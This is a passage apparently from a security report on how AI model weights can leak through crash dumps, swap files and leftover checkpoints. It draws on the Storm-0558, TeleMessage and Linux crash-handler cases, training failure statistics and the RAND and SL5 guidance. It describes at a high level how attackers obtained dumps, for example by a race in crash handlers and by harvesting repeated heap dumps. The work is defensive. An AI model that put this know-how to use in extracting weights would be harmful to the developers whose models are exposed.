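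The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft realised its mistake soon after publishing the original account. Microsoft told the Board about it in November 2023 but did not correct the page until four months later, after repeated questions. Microsoft's investigators had considered 46 explanations, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and had no logs or other evidence showing that the key had been in a crash dump.

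According to the Board, Microsoft came to consider the dump theory no more probable than the other explanations. In its correction, however, Microsoft still called it the "leading hypothesis" that key material had left the secure environment through operational errors and that the group had accessed it in the debugging environment. This hypothesis keeps most of the original route but no longer requires a crash dump. Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network through the engineer's account in 2021, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting that intrusion to the theft of the key.

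The case therefore doesn't establish that a dump leaked the key, but the company that knew the system best found that route plausible, despite an isolated network, automatic redaction and scans for credentials. AI developers have reason to take the same route seriously, particularly if their crash tools don't treat weights as sensitive data.

Microsoft could not confirm the theory or rule it out because logs were missing. More than two years passed between the crash and the discovery of the intrusion. Someone could have deleted the dump in that time, so the failure to find it is weak evidence that it never existed. A company that discovered a theft of model weights this late would have the same difficulty, since systemd deletes crash dumps after a few days by default.

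Microsoft also searched its network for other copies of the key. A developer could search for stray copies of model weights in a similar way, because even a short run of bytes from a weight file is unlikely to occur anywhere else. The developer would have to unpack compressed dumps and search for separate byte samples from each version of the model, including quantized ones.

### TeleMessage's public memory dumps

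The data in the TeleMessage breach is known to have leaked through memory dumps, because journalists have the stolen dumps. TeleMessage, an Israeli company, sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp and other messaging apps that archived customers' messages. Its customers included US government agencies. 404 Media broke the news in May 2025 in *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*.

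TeleMessage's archive server used Spring Boot Actuator, a set of monitoring tools for Java programs. One of them produces a heap dump, a file containing the memory where a Java program keeps its data. According to *CVE-2025-48927 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), the company had left this tool exposed. Lee (2025) explained in *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked* that anyone who opened a particular web address received a roughly 150 MB snapshot of the server's memory, without the server having to crash first. The hacker told Lee that the whole break-in took "about 15-20 minutes".

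On 4 May 2025, the hacker opened the address repeatedly and collected 2,729 dumps. Lee (2025), in *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more*, put their total size at 384 GB. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a non-profit that archives leaked documents, gave 410 GB for the same collection. The figures agree if Lee's software counted in binary units, as many programs do.

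Lee wrote a program to extract complete records from the dumps. It found records of 44,503 users and 60,012 messages, of which 36,388 were readable and the rest encrypted. He had previously found private keys in the dumps. NVD's *CVE-2025-48928 Detail* adds that the dumps could also contain passwords people had sent to the server.

The dumps contained whatever was in memory that day, not a full copy of the archive, so Lee might find one message from a group chat and none of the others. About 80% of the messages were from that month, though the oldest dated from November 2022. In *Hacker who breached communications app used by Trump aide stole government data*, Reuters identified more than 60 government users and confirmed that some of the data were authentic, but found nothing clearly sensitive in its limited review. A former National Security Agency specialist told Reuters that the record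 of who had contacted whom, and when, would be valuable to a spy even without the messages.

Repeated dumps were useful to this hacker because the server's memory kept changing as new messages arrived. A model's weights don't change while it is being served, so one complete dump of a model server would be enough to capture them. A Java heap dump is also unlikely to contain weights, because most model servers use Python or C++ and keep the weights in memory that Java doesn't manage.

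A closer parallel to the TeleMessage incident is any debugging tool that produces a dump on request. NVIDIA's user-triggered GPU dump requires access to the server, but an operator who built a web page to trigger it and left that page open to the public would repeat TeleMessage's mistake with far larger files.

*Checking the Scope of CVE-2025-48927* (h0wdy, 2025) reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen 2,006 internet addresses scanning for Spring Boot Actuator tools over 90 days. Most were checking a harmless status page that can reveal that a server uses the software. The figure measures interest in these tools and doesn't show how many memory dumps anyone obtained.

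### Crash handlers that trusted the wrong process

A crash dump can also leak to another user of the same machine if the crash handler gives that user permission to read it. In May 2025, Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025) disclosed such flaws in the two main Linux crash handlers. CVE-2025-5054 affected Apport, which Ubuntu uses, and CVE-2025-4598 affected systemd-coredump.

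Both flaws involved programs that run with more rights than the user who starts them, such as the one that checks passwords, which has to read a file that ordinary users can't open. If such a program crashes, only an administrator should be able to read the dump. But the handlers set access to the dump by examining the process after the crash, and a user could replace it with a harmless process of their own before the check. The handler then gave that user access to the dump.

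| | Apport | systemd-coredump |
|---|---|---|
| Who could exploit it | A user with an ordinary account and the ability to create isolated environments | A user with an ordinary account |
| How much they could read | About the first 64 KB of a dump | The saved dump |
| What Qualys recovered | Password hashes (scrambled forms of users' passwords) | Password hashes, half of a server's private SSH key, and other users' scheduled tasks |

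Some of the data in the last column came from another weakness in systemd-coredump. Some background services start with full administrator rights and then switch to the account of the user they are serving. The Linux kernel sets a marker on such processes, but systemd-coredump ignored it, so the user could crash the service and read secrets from when it still had full rights.

A separate notice from Qualys (2025) lists Ubuntu releases since 16.04, Fedora 40 and 41, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 as affected. Debian was safe by default because it installs no crash handler. Writing for Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, Galland (2025) reported in *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available* that the flaws had a medium severity of 4.7 out of 10. He considered the practical impact limited because the demonstrated attack yielded only hashed passwords. The SSH key that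 Qualys partly recovered from systemd's dumps suggests that dumps of other programs could reveal more. Qualys carried out these attacks on its own test machines, and neither it nor Canonical reported a real theft.

The fix has two parts. Handlers must now always check the kernel's marker before letting an ordinary user read a dump. The kernel now gives the handler a fixed reference to the process that crashed, so the handler can detect if another process has replaced it. In a reply on the same security mailing list, van der Waa (2025) reported that the kernel developer Christian Brauner had added the kernel change to all stable versions of Linux. The full fix requires both an updated handler and an updated kernel.

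These flaws would rarely have exposed a model's weights. A model server usually runs under one account throughout, without extra rights, so another user could not have claimed its dump this way. The exception would be a tool that loads the weights as an administrator and then continues under the account of whoever requested the job. Even then, an attacker could have read only 64 KB through Apport, about one part in 30 million of a 2 TB model. Through systemd, the attacker could have read everything the handler had saved, up to 32 GiB by default.

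Administrators who could not update immediately could temporarily use a setting that turns off dumps from programs with extra rights. The setting does not affect dumps from an ordinary model server, so an operator who used it would still need to protect those.

Until December 2022, systemd-coredump let users read dumps of any program they had started, including programs that ran with extra rights. Its developers added a check that month, and Qualys bypassed it in 2025. Qualys also cites four earlier attacks on Apport, from 2015 to 2021, that relied on replacing a crashed process. An operator who protects a dump with file permissions alone is therefore trusting software that has repeatedly had this kind of flaw.

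### How size changes the risk

A signing key may be only a few hundred bytes long, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, roughly a billion times as much. A key fits in almost any dump, even a truncated one, and can leave a network in a single email or in the background traffic of any program.

Moving weights takes longer. The hacker who copied 410 GB from TeleMessage in at most a day must have averaged at least 4.7 MB per second. The table compares that speed with 100 MB per second, close to the limit of an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

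| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 5 MB per second | Time at 100 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | A few hundred bytes | Under a second | Under a second |
| One TeleMessage dump | 150 MB | 30 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Full memory of one DGX B300 accelerator | 288 GB | 16 hours | 48 minutes |
| Weights of a 2 TB model | 2 TB | 4.6 days | 5.6 hours |

Compression would shrink model weights far less than it shrank the TeleMessage dumps, because weights are varied numbers with little repetition. Lee's 384 GB of dumps came in a 54 GB archive because they were thousands of snapshots of the same server and contained mostly the same data.

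A transfer that lasts hours or days gives the owner a chance to notice and stop it, and limits on outbound bandwidth can make it take longer. But a model's size protects it this way only if someone is monitoring transfers. The TeleMessage hacker took more data in one day than a full dump of a DGX B300 accelerator would contain, and none of the accounts of the breach mentions any interruption to the downloads.

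Complete dumps are also rarer for large model servers, because they take enough time and space to give engineers practical reasons to leave the weights out. A crash handler can save the memory of a smaller process, such as one that holds a signing key, in seconds, and staff can routinely move the file elsewhere for debugging.

Finding a misplaced copy of model weights also requires different methods. Microsoft's scanners looked for credentials, which are small and can be anywhere in a file. A dump containing a large part of a model would stand out in a list of a server's largest files, although this search could miss a 32 GiB fragment on a machine that stores large datasets.

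The theft of model weights is worse than the theft of a key, however, because the owner cannot disable a stolen copy the way it could cancel a key. In June 2023, Microsoft cancelled the key that Storm-0558 had stolen, and the group almost immediately went back to phishing, or tricking people into giving up access.

### The public record of leaked weights

No public report appears to describe a model's weights escaping through a crash dump, a scratch drive or uncleared memory. The best-known leak, of Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023, presumably came from someone who had received the weights from Meta after filling in an application form. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* reports that a user of the online forum 4chan posted a torrent, a file that lets people download data from one another, for two versions of the model. The larger one had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 GB at two bytes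 each.

The LLaMA leak shows that a size of more than a hundred gigabytes doesn't stop model weights from spreading once people can share the work of distributing them, and that the owner has little control afterwards. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* predicted that responsible researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors would use the leaked copy.

Meta's leak became known because someone posted the weights publicly. A spy agency or a competitor would have strong reason to keep a stolen model secret. The absence of reports is therefore some evidence against thefts that end in publication, but much weaker evidence against thefts by people who only want to use the model.

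The theft of a model is also harder to detect than the Storm-0558 intrusion was, because the thief runs the model on their own machines, where its use leaves no traces for the developer to find. The Storm-0558 hackers had to use the stolen key on Microsoft's systems, where their activity did leave traces. Microsoft did not detect the intrusion itself, but the State Department did, because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes.

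A developer might not report a leak even if it found one. An engineer who discovers an old dump in a shared folder may delete it without checking whether anyone else has read it. If the access logs are gone, the developer may have no confirmed theft to announce.

A simple calculation shows how little the silence reveals. Suppose that each theft of this kind had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that five thefts would all remain unknown is:

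0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real chance. If the chance were nine in ten, five hidden thefts would be extremely unlikely.

The lack of public reports is equally poor evidence that secret thefts have taken place. Few companies have closed models worth the effort, and a thief may find it easier to recruit an insider or take over an account that can already read the weight files than to recover weights from a crash dump.

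## How many copies a cluster produces, and why they are hard to count

No operator appears to have published a count of the dumps, stray checkpoints and leftover shards on its machines. Several have published how often their training jobs fail, and dumps and abandoned files usually result from such failures. These failure rates, combined with how a model is spread over its servers, give a rough idea of how fast copies could build up.

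### How often large jobs fail

The best-known record of training interruptions is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 GPUs. It had planned 47 of these, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, or nearly eight a day. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because automation handled the rest, so nobody had much reason to log in to most of the failed servers and see what was still on them.

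*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions by cause for a newer Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The last column of the table is inferred from how dumps work, since neither paper reports what the failures left behind.

| Cause | Llama 3 | Newer job | What it could leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 | Perhaps a host dump, but no GPU dump |
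| GPU memory | 91 | 163 | The same |
| Device on the server's internal PCIe links | Not listed | 122 | The same |
| Software bug | 54 | 48 | A host dump, and a GPU dump if the feature is on and the bug caused an invalid memory access |
| Communication timeout | 7 | 61 | Host dumps, possibly on many servers |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 36 | The same |
| Host maintenance | 32 | 42 | Files on local drives |
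| Operating-system fault or reboot | Not listed | 77 | A file of host memory, if kdump is on |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 37 | Tensors that engineers save while investigating |
| Solid-state drive | 3 | 30 | Files on a drive that may refuse to delete them |
| Other | 43 | 12 | Varies |

(The Llama 3 paper gives the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but the counts add up to 419 only with 148, which is 35%.)

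Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions in each job to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Hardware errors do not trigger NVIDIA's GPU dumps, so most of these interruptions would have left no copy of accelerator memory even with dumps enabled. That percentage is only a rough guide, however. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes assigning causes as noisy. A communication timeout, for example, may mean that the network failed, or that one process was still loading data and never joined in.

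Two smaller operators have published figures for newer chips. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an openly published model with 501 billion parameters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, covers a cluster of 63 servers. Dividing the figures by the number of GPUs makes the records easier to compare.

| Record | GPUs | Failures | Failures per 1,000 GPUs per day |
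|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 0.47 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.29, with eight GPUs per server |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimated | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 0.80 |
| Reflection AI | 6,144 | 103 in about 20 days | 0.83 |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 0.61 |

The rates differ by a factor of three, partly because the operators count different things. Reflection AI counts every recovery of the job, while Lablup includes servers that had only become slow. Meta's two newer figures are also hard to reconcile. At the measured rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, but Meta's other figure is one every 18 minutes, so the failure rate per GPU may be higher on its largest cluster.

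The biggest collection of incidents is in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which lists about 55,000 over three months, across 778,135 jobs of all sizes. More than a third were CUDA errors. In one month, ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 of them caused by its engineers' own code. This is the type of error for which You recommends GPU dumps, so a large operator may have about two occasions a day to turn them on.

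### A worked upper bound

Meta's layout for Llama 3 makes it possible to estimate how long a complete set of shards would take to accumulate. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 810 GB. Meta divided the model into 16 pipeline stages, each containing some of the layers, and the eight GPUs of one server shared the work of one stage. Sixteen servers therefore held a full set of weights, about 51 GB each, and 128 such groups trained side by side on different data:

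8 GPUs × 16 stages × 128 groups = 16,384 GPUs

While the job ran, its 2,048 servers thus held 128 full sets in accelerator memory, all of them intended.

Suppose that every unexpected interruption left one full dump, covering all eight GPUs of a single server, and that each stage was equally likely to be the one affected. The first dump always adds a new stage, but later ones increasingly repeat stages that earlier dumps already contain. The average number of dumps needed to cover all 16 stages is:

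16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54

At Meta's rate of interruptions, this would take about seven days. That rate is an upper bound on how fast copies accumulate if each failure leaves at most one dump. Different assumptions give very different results.

| What leaves a dump | Dumps needed | Time for a complete set |
|---|---|---|
| Every interruption, from one whole server | 54 | 7 days |
| Software bugs only, from one whole server | 54 | 54 days |
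| Every interruption, from one GPU | 695 | 90 days |
| Software bugs only, from one GPU | 695 | Nearly two years |
| Every interruption, from every server in the job | One from each server | The first interruption |

The second row is more realistic than the first, but even one dump per software bug is a high estimate because GPU dumps are off by default. The rows for a single GPU matter because training software usually runs a separate process on each GPU, and a GPU dump covers only the process that failed. The model is then split into 128 pieces of about 6 GB each instead of 16 pieces of 51 GB.

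The timing of a crash can also reduce the total. Meta's software spreads the permanent copy of each stage across the 128 groups. A server gathers the full weights of its stage for the calculation, keeps them until it has computed the corrections, and can then release them. A crash between steps might therefore capture only the server's permanent share, about 0.4 GB.

Deletion matters even more. Under the first row's assumptions, if a clean-up job deleted every dump after three days, about 23 would exist at any time. They would cover 12 of the 16 stages on average, and the chance of finding all 16 at a given moment would be below 1%. A thief could still collect the files as they appeared, but would have to stay in the network longer.

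The stages would also come from different moments in training. Salpekar and colleagues report that their largest job averaged about 20 seconds per step. At that speed, seven days is roughly 30,000 steps. The experiments that mixed layers combined checkpoints only a few hundred steps apart.

### When one failure leaves many copies

The last row of the table is the exception to the upper bound. In large training jobs, the processes depend on one another, so when one crashes, the others soon fail too. *Enhancing Large-Scale AI Training Efficiency* (2024) explains how this happened in a job on 4,096 GPUs that crashed 40 times in a month. After one worker crashed, the others waited for its reply until the communication library reported an error on each of them. If an operator has enabled crash dumps on every machine and these secondary failures trigger them, a single fault could leave every shard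 on disk, all from nearly the same training step.

Ordinary host dumps are more likely, because a lost connection is not an error in a GPU kernel. They usually contain little of a training job's weights, but they could contain more with the checkpointing software that Reflection AI describes. To save a checkpoint without pausing the job, the software copies the data from the GPUs into buffers in host memory, which the training process shares with a separate checkpoint service. A dump of either process at that moment could include a shard. The service also keeps running after the training job ends, so it can finish writing a checkpoint after a crash.

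Automatic retries add to the number of crashes. Lablup analysed 12 chains in which software kept restarting a failed job, typically every 11 minutes. The chains contained 73 attempts, and only four succeeded. One unresolved fault can therefore produce several dumps but appear as a single incident in a list of failures.

Newer training methods should reduce this effect. Salpekar and colleagues designed theirs so that only the group of GPUs containing the fault restarts, while the others continue. But a single group still contains thousands of GPUs and a full set of weights.

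### One dump from a serving machine

On serving machines, the weights don't have to be collected from many dumps. Each server in Lablup's cluster has eight GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, or 1,536 GB in total, so a single server could serve the 810 GB model. A full dump of its GPUs would contain every weight, which reduces the average number of dumps needed from 54 to one.

A company running 1,000 such servers, each holding the whole model, would have a failure about every ten hours at the rate Meta measured in training. The same restrictions on GPU dumps apply, so few failures would leave a copy, but each copy would be complete and from a single version of the model.

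Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, also involves a lot of serving. Reflection AI ran such a job on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, using roughly 80% of the job's resources to generate attempts. It recorded 99 failures, of which only about 16% affected the trainer. Most of the others would have affected the serving side, where each instance holds a complete model. Even if each instance occupied a full rack of 72 GPUs, the job would have held more than 100 complete copies at a time. An estimate based on training servers alone would miss most of the places where a whole model could leak.

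### Why an inventory misses copies

People choose the names and locations of official weight files, so an inventory of them is fairly easy to keep. Incidental copies have no standard name or format. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examined the traces left by programs that run models on personal computers. For llama.cpp, the main sign of use was a file ending in ".gguf", in whichever folder the user had chosen. A GPU dump of the same model would have a different ending and would lack the labels that a proper model file contains.

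Investigators often look for known files by their hashes. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Searching by hash therefore finds exact copies reliably but misses nearly all others, such as a shard, a compressed file or a dump that surrounds the weights with other data.

Training changes a checkpoint's file hash even when it changes very few weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) measured reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored in BF16, a common two-byte format. More than 99.4% of the stored weights were unchanged after a step, because most updates were too small to alter the rounded values. A checkpoint from one step later would be almost identical but have an unrelated hash.

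Copies in memory are hard to count because they leave no files. Reflection AI, for example, sends new weights directly from the trainer's memory to the serving machines, which pass them on to one another. These transfers would not appear in a file search or in the storage system's access log. Counting the copies would require a snapshot of every machine's memory, and the snapshots would themselves contain copies of the weights.

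Servers also go out of use regularly. At Reflection AI, automatic checks remove a faulty server from use, and another system then tries to reboot it, power-cycle it or hand it over to the supplier. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month, with many cases needing the manufacturer's involvement. If that rate applies to servers, a cluster of 2,048 would have between 41 and 102 failures a month. A server that does not start cannot run a clean-up script, and a scan of the cluster misses it because it is offline.

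ByteDance sometimes removes healthy machines along with faulty ones, because this is faster than identifying exactly which ones are faulty. In one case that Wan and colleagues describe, the company removed six machines and tested them for several days before finding two with defective chips. ByteDance's software keeps checkpoints on local drives and in the memory of other machines, so a removed server may still hold part of a recent checkpoint.

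The newer Meta job had a growing number of failures from a firmware bug that put solid-state drives into read-only mode. An operator cannot delete or overwrite files on such a drive, but another computer may still be able to read them. The operator has to destroy the drive unless its own erase command still works or its encryption key can still be destroyed.

Many failures end the training processes but leave the hardware usable, according to *Leto* (2026), which cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the processes resolved 73% of failures. In ByteDance's largest jobs, retrying resolved 22.7%. According to Lablup's list of error codes, a GPU that loses its connection needs a reboot, but an illegal memory access needs only a restart of the program. An illegal memory access is also the error most likely to trigger a GPU dump, so the server returns to use immediately with the dump file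 still on its drive.

Deletion records cannot establish how many copies remain. They show only that software removed a file's name, and the contents may survive in the drive's flash memory.

### Searching for the weights themselves

A search for short byte samples from the weights, like Microsoft's search for other copies of its signing key, avoids some of these problems. Suppose a developer takes 16 consecutive weights, or 32 bytes, from each gigabyte of the 810 GB model. That gives 810 samples, and a full dump of one training server would contain about 51 of them.

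Unlike a hash, such a list tolerates small changes. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) cites reports in which 1.5–2.0% of stored weights changed at each step of reinforcement learning. At 2%, and if the changes were independent, the chance that a sample survives one step is:

0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72%

A list one step old would still match about 37 of the 51 samples, and one match is enough to flag a file.

Older lists do much worse. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared models before and after a full course of further training. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged. About a quarter of the samples would survive at 92%, but practically none would at 36%. Fine-tuning on example answers left only 0.6–18.8% unchanged, so a list made from the original model would almost certainly miss its fine-tuned version. Initial training probably alters the bytes faster than reinforcement learning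 because it makes larger corrections. Llama 3's peak learning rate, which scales the corrections, was 80 times the value in *NeMo-DCR*'s measurements.

Recognising small fragments requires many more samples. To recognise any 4 KB page of swap, the developer would need a sample from every 4 KB of the model, or about 200 million samples. The list would take up more than 6 GB and contain nearly 1% of the weights. Storing hashes of the samples instead would avoid creating another partial copy.

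Some tools flag large files whose contents look random, which requires no samples of the weights. Random-looking contents are a common sign of encryption or compression, but a weaker sign of model weights. In BF16, one byte of each weight holds its sign and most of its exponent, which sets its approximate magnitude. Most weights in a layer have similar magnitudes, so this byte usually takes one of a few values, while the other byte is close to random. A detector with a high randomness threshold could therefore miss uncompressed weights and flag thousands of compressed datasets. Looking for alternating predictable and random bytes should work better, though 4-bit weights lack this pattern.

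### Tracking where the weights have been

Operators can also record which machines receive weights, and they already have much of this information. Salpekar and colleagues describe a fault in which 32 consecutive parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped in value. The engineers found the machine responsible by using the mapping between the model and its servers. The same mapping, stored with dates, would show which part of the model each server had held and when.

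A log of weight transfers shows the operator which machines to clean, but it doesn't list the copies on them, and it misses any transfer its designers didn't anticipate. Tracking every later movement of the data would be much harder, because the operating system writes dumps, swap and cached files without involving the software that loaded the weights.

Failure records help show which servers to search first for leftover copies. Lablup found that three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Those three would be sensible places to start, but operators sometimes excluded a server because it was slow or as a precaution, and such exclusions leave no crash dump.

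The closest thing to a published detection rate comes from Meta's tool for diagnosing stalled jobs. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures across dozens of jobs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the rest, it included that server in a short list of candidates. This is good evidence that an operator can quickly learn where a dump is likely to be, but it doesn't measure how often dumps are found. Nobody appears to have measured what share of stray weights any search finds.

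### Testing the clean-up with planted data

An operator could measure this directly by extending the known-pattern test for accelerator memory to host memory and temporary checkpoints. The operator would crash a test job on purpose, run the usual clean-up, and then search for the pattern. The test should not use real weights, because a failed test would leave copies of them behind.

The number of tests determines how much a clean result is worth. If the clean-up failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row would be:

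0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If an operator checked 300 test crashes and found no leftover data, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of crashes of the kinds it tested leave any. Meta ran 1,500 planned failures, which shows that an operator can run enough tests, and similar experiments could check for leftover data with little extra work.

These tests can miss copies, because the search cannot read drive pages that are hidden from the computer, and a deliberate crash may not resemble a real hardware fault. The operator should also plant some copies after the clean-up to check that the search finds them, because a broken search would find nothing even if copies remained.

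### Rebuilding machines instead of searching them

Searching a drive for weights means reading all of it, which takes about as long as overwriting it and can still miss something. An operator can instead assume that every machine that held weights still has some, then restart each one, destroy the keys to its local drives and install a fresh copy of its software.

This conflicts with how operators recover quickly. Reflection AI keeps compiled GPU code on local drives so that restarts can reuse it, and its median time to resume training was 9.7 minutes. ByteDance updates training code without replacing the environment the job runs in, which made recovery up to 11 times as fast in its tests. Both methods save time by preserving the machine's state, which may include old dumps and temporary files. A full rebuild after each of 103 failures would be hard to justify when it leaves thousands of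 GPUs idle.

Spare machines let an operator rebuild a faulty server while training continues. ByteDance keeps a pool of servers that are already checked and set up, and swaps one in when it removes a faulty machine. Reflection AI already tests each repaired server for 2 to 2.5 hours before returning it to work, so erasing its drives at the same point would add little delay. The test stresses the GPUs, processor and network links, which probably overwrites much of the memory but would not clear files from the drives.

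The operator also needs to rebuild machines that never fail, either at the end of a job or on a fixed schedule. A server has to be rebuilt before it leaves for repair too. If it no longer starts, this may not be possible, but the operator can keep the drives and send the rest. These steps don't delete dumps that a log collector or an engineer has already copied elsewhere, so the operator still has to search the shared storage where such files end up.

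## What security guidance for model weights requires

Guidance on protecting weights rests on expert judgement, because nobody has measured how many thefts a given rule prevents. The best-known recommendations come from RAND, which interviewed 32 specialists, including 14 staff at leading AI companies. It sorted their advice into five security levels, meant as a guide for security teams rather than a certification standard.

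### RAND's five levels

Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and adds measures to those of the lower levels. The table lists the measures that matter most for stray copies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules on copies | Rules on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep sensitive data on company systems | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Keep weights on servers only; block or search for copies that break the rules | None |
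| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places | Interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Keep weights in physically separate setups | A hardware limit on all outgoing connections |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on an isolated network or in tamperproof hardware | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network, by any route |

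None of the levels has a rule written for crash dumps, but SL2 forbids copying weights into "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", and a core dump fits that description. RAND accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies, and asks the organisation either to prevent copies that break the rules or to search its network for them regularly.

RAND's guidance is not quite consistent about the security level at which copies of the weights must be centralised. Its summary of SL2 says that keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems is critical, but the detailed requirement appears only at SL3. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and no more than 20 people can make one. A crash handler that saves a model server's memory copies the weights without this approval.

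### Hardened interfaces and output limits

At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to work.

- A narrow interface accepts text and returns the model's output. A version for researchers also exchanges the intermediate numbers needed for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.
- A rate-limited server runs any code a researcher uploads but caps the total output, for example at less than 1% of the weights' size per year.
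- An isolated network lets engineers handle the weights freely, on machines with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

A narrow interface must do more than block copying of the weight file. RAND points out that if a function returns one weight at a time, someone can extract all of them by calling it repeatedly. RAND also notes that popular debugging software fits none of the three designs, because it gives full access to the weights. An engineer who opened a full GPU dump at an ordinary desk would therefore break the SL3 rules. The engineer could open it on the isolated network, but RAND limits access to that network to 50 people.

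RAND's sample limits for the rate-limited server could still let an intruder who controlled every account steal a whole model. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher and a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. It also advises assuming that a thief would take only four bits of each weight, which reduces a 2 TB model to 500 GB. Extracting that much would take about 42 years with one account but only ten months with all 50. Together the accounts could export 600 GB a year, which is 30 times the 1% limit for a model of this size.

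SL4 extends the limit to every network connection and enforces it in hardware, for instance with low-bandwidth cables. RAND's example is 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 2 TB model:

2,000 GB × 5% = 100 GB per year ≈ 3.2 KB per second

At that speed, the four-bit version would take five years to leave and a full dump of one DGX B300 accelerator nearly three.

The limit is also very tight for a public service. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 3.2 KB per second is about 800 tokens per second, which a single busy server could exceed. This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

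SL5 allows 50 GB a month, or 600 GB a year, to leave the isolated network. This limit is stricter than its size suggests because it counts everything that leaves, including hard drives and paper, and several people have to review each transfer. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

### The SL5 standard

Current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The institute's SL5 Task Force wants to change that by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes a network with no outside connections. This network contains Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and serving.

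An enclave runs only a minimal set of approved programs, which the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed. The standard bans interactive coding environments there, so an engineer presumably could not explore a dump in an ordinary debugger. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. The limit is meant to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices an attempt to steal the weights. The standard does not specify a rate. According to the standard, the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave.

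Its control list doesn't cover core dumps, data left in memory or clearing drives. The closest entry is a suggestion that an accelerator might erase its sensitive data when it detects tampering. The omission is weak evidence of the task force's priorities, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs. The complete standard is planned to build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline for classified data. That baseline includes FedRAMP High, the strictest set of rules in the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

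One hardware requirement would prevent many incidental copies. Weights must reach the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator must decrypt them only after blocking the host from reading its memory. Host memory would then contain only encrypted weights, and so would any core dump, swap file or page cache made from it. Current chips do not fully meet this requirement. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's processor.

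The enclave rules alone would not have this effect. An operating system's crash handler could be one of the approved programs, and it would still write memory to disk inside the enclave.

### Two general controls on leftover data

The standard takes its format from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of controls that US agencies and many companies use. Two of those controls, SC-4 and MP-6, deal directly with leftover data.

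SC-4 requires an organisation to prevent "unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources". In practice, one user must not be able to read data that another left in a resource the system has since reclaimed. The control is in NIST's moderate and high baselines and also covers encrypted data, according to CSF Tools' reference page *SC-4*. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* shows a closely matching rule in SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for government contractors, with registers, cache, main memory and hard disks as examples of shared resources. RAND's SL3 calls for the measures in SP 800-171, so it implicitly includes this protection.

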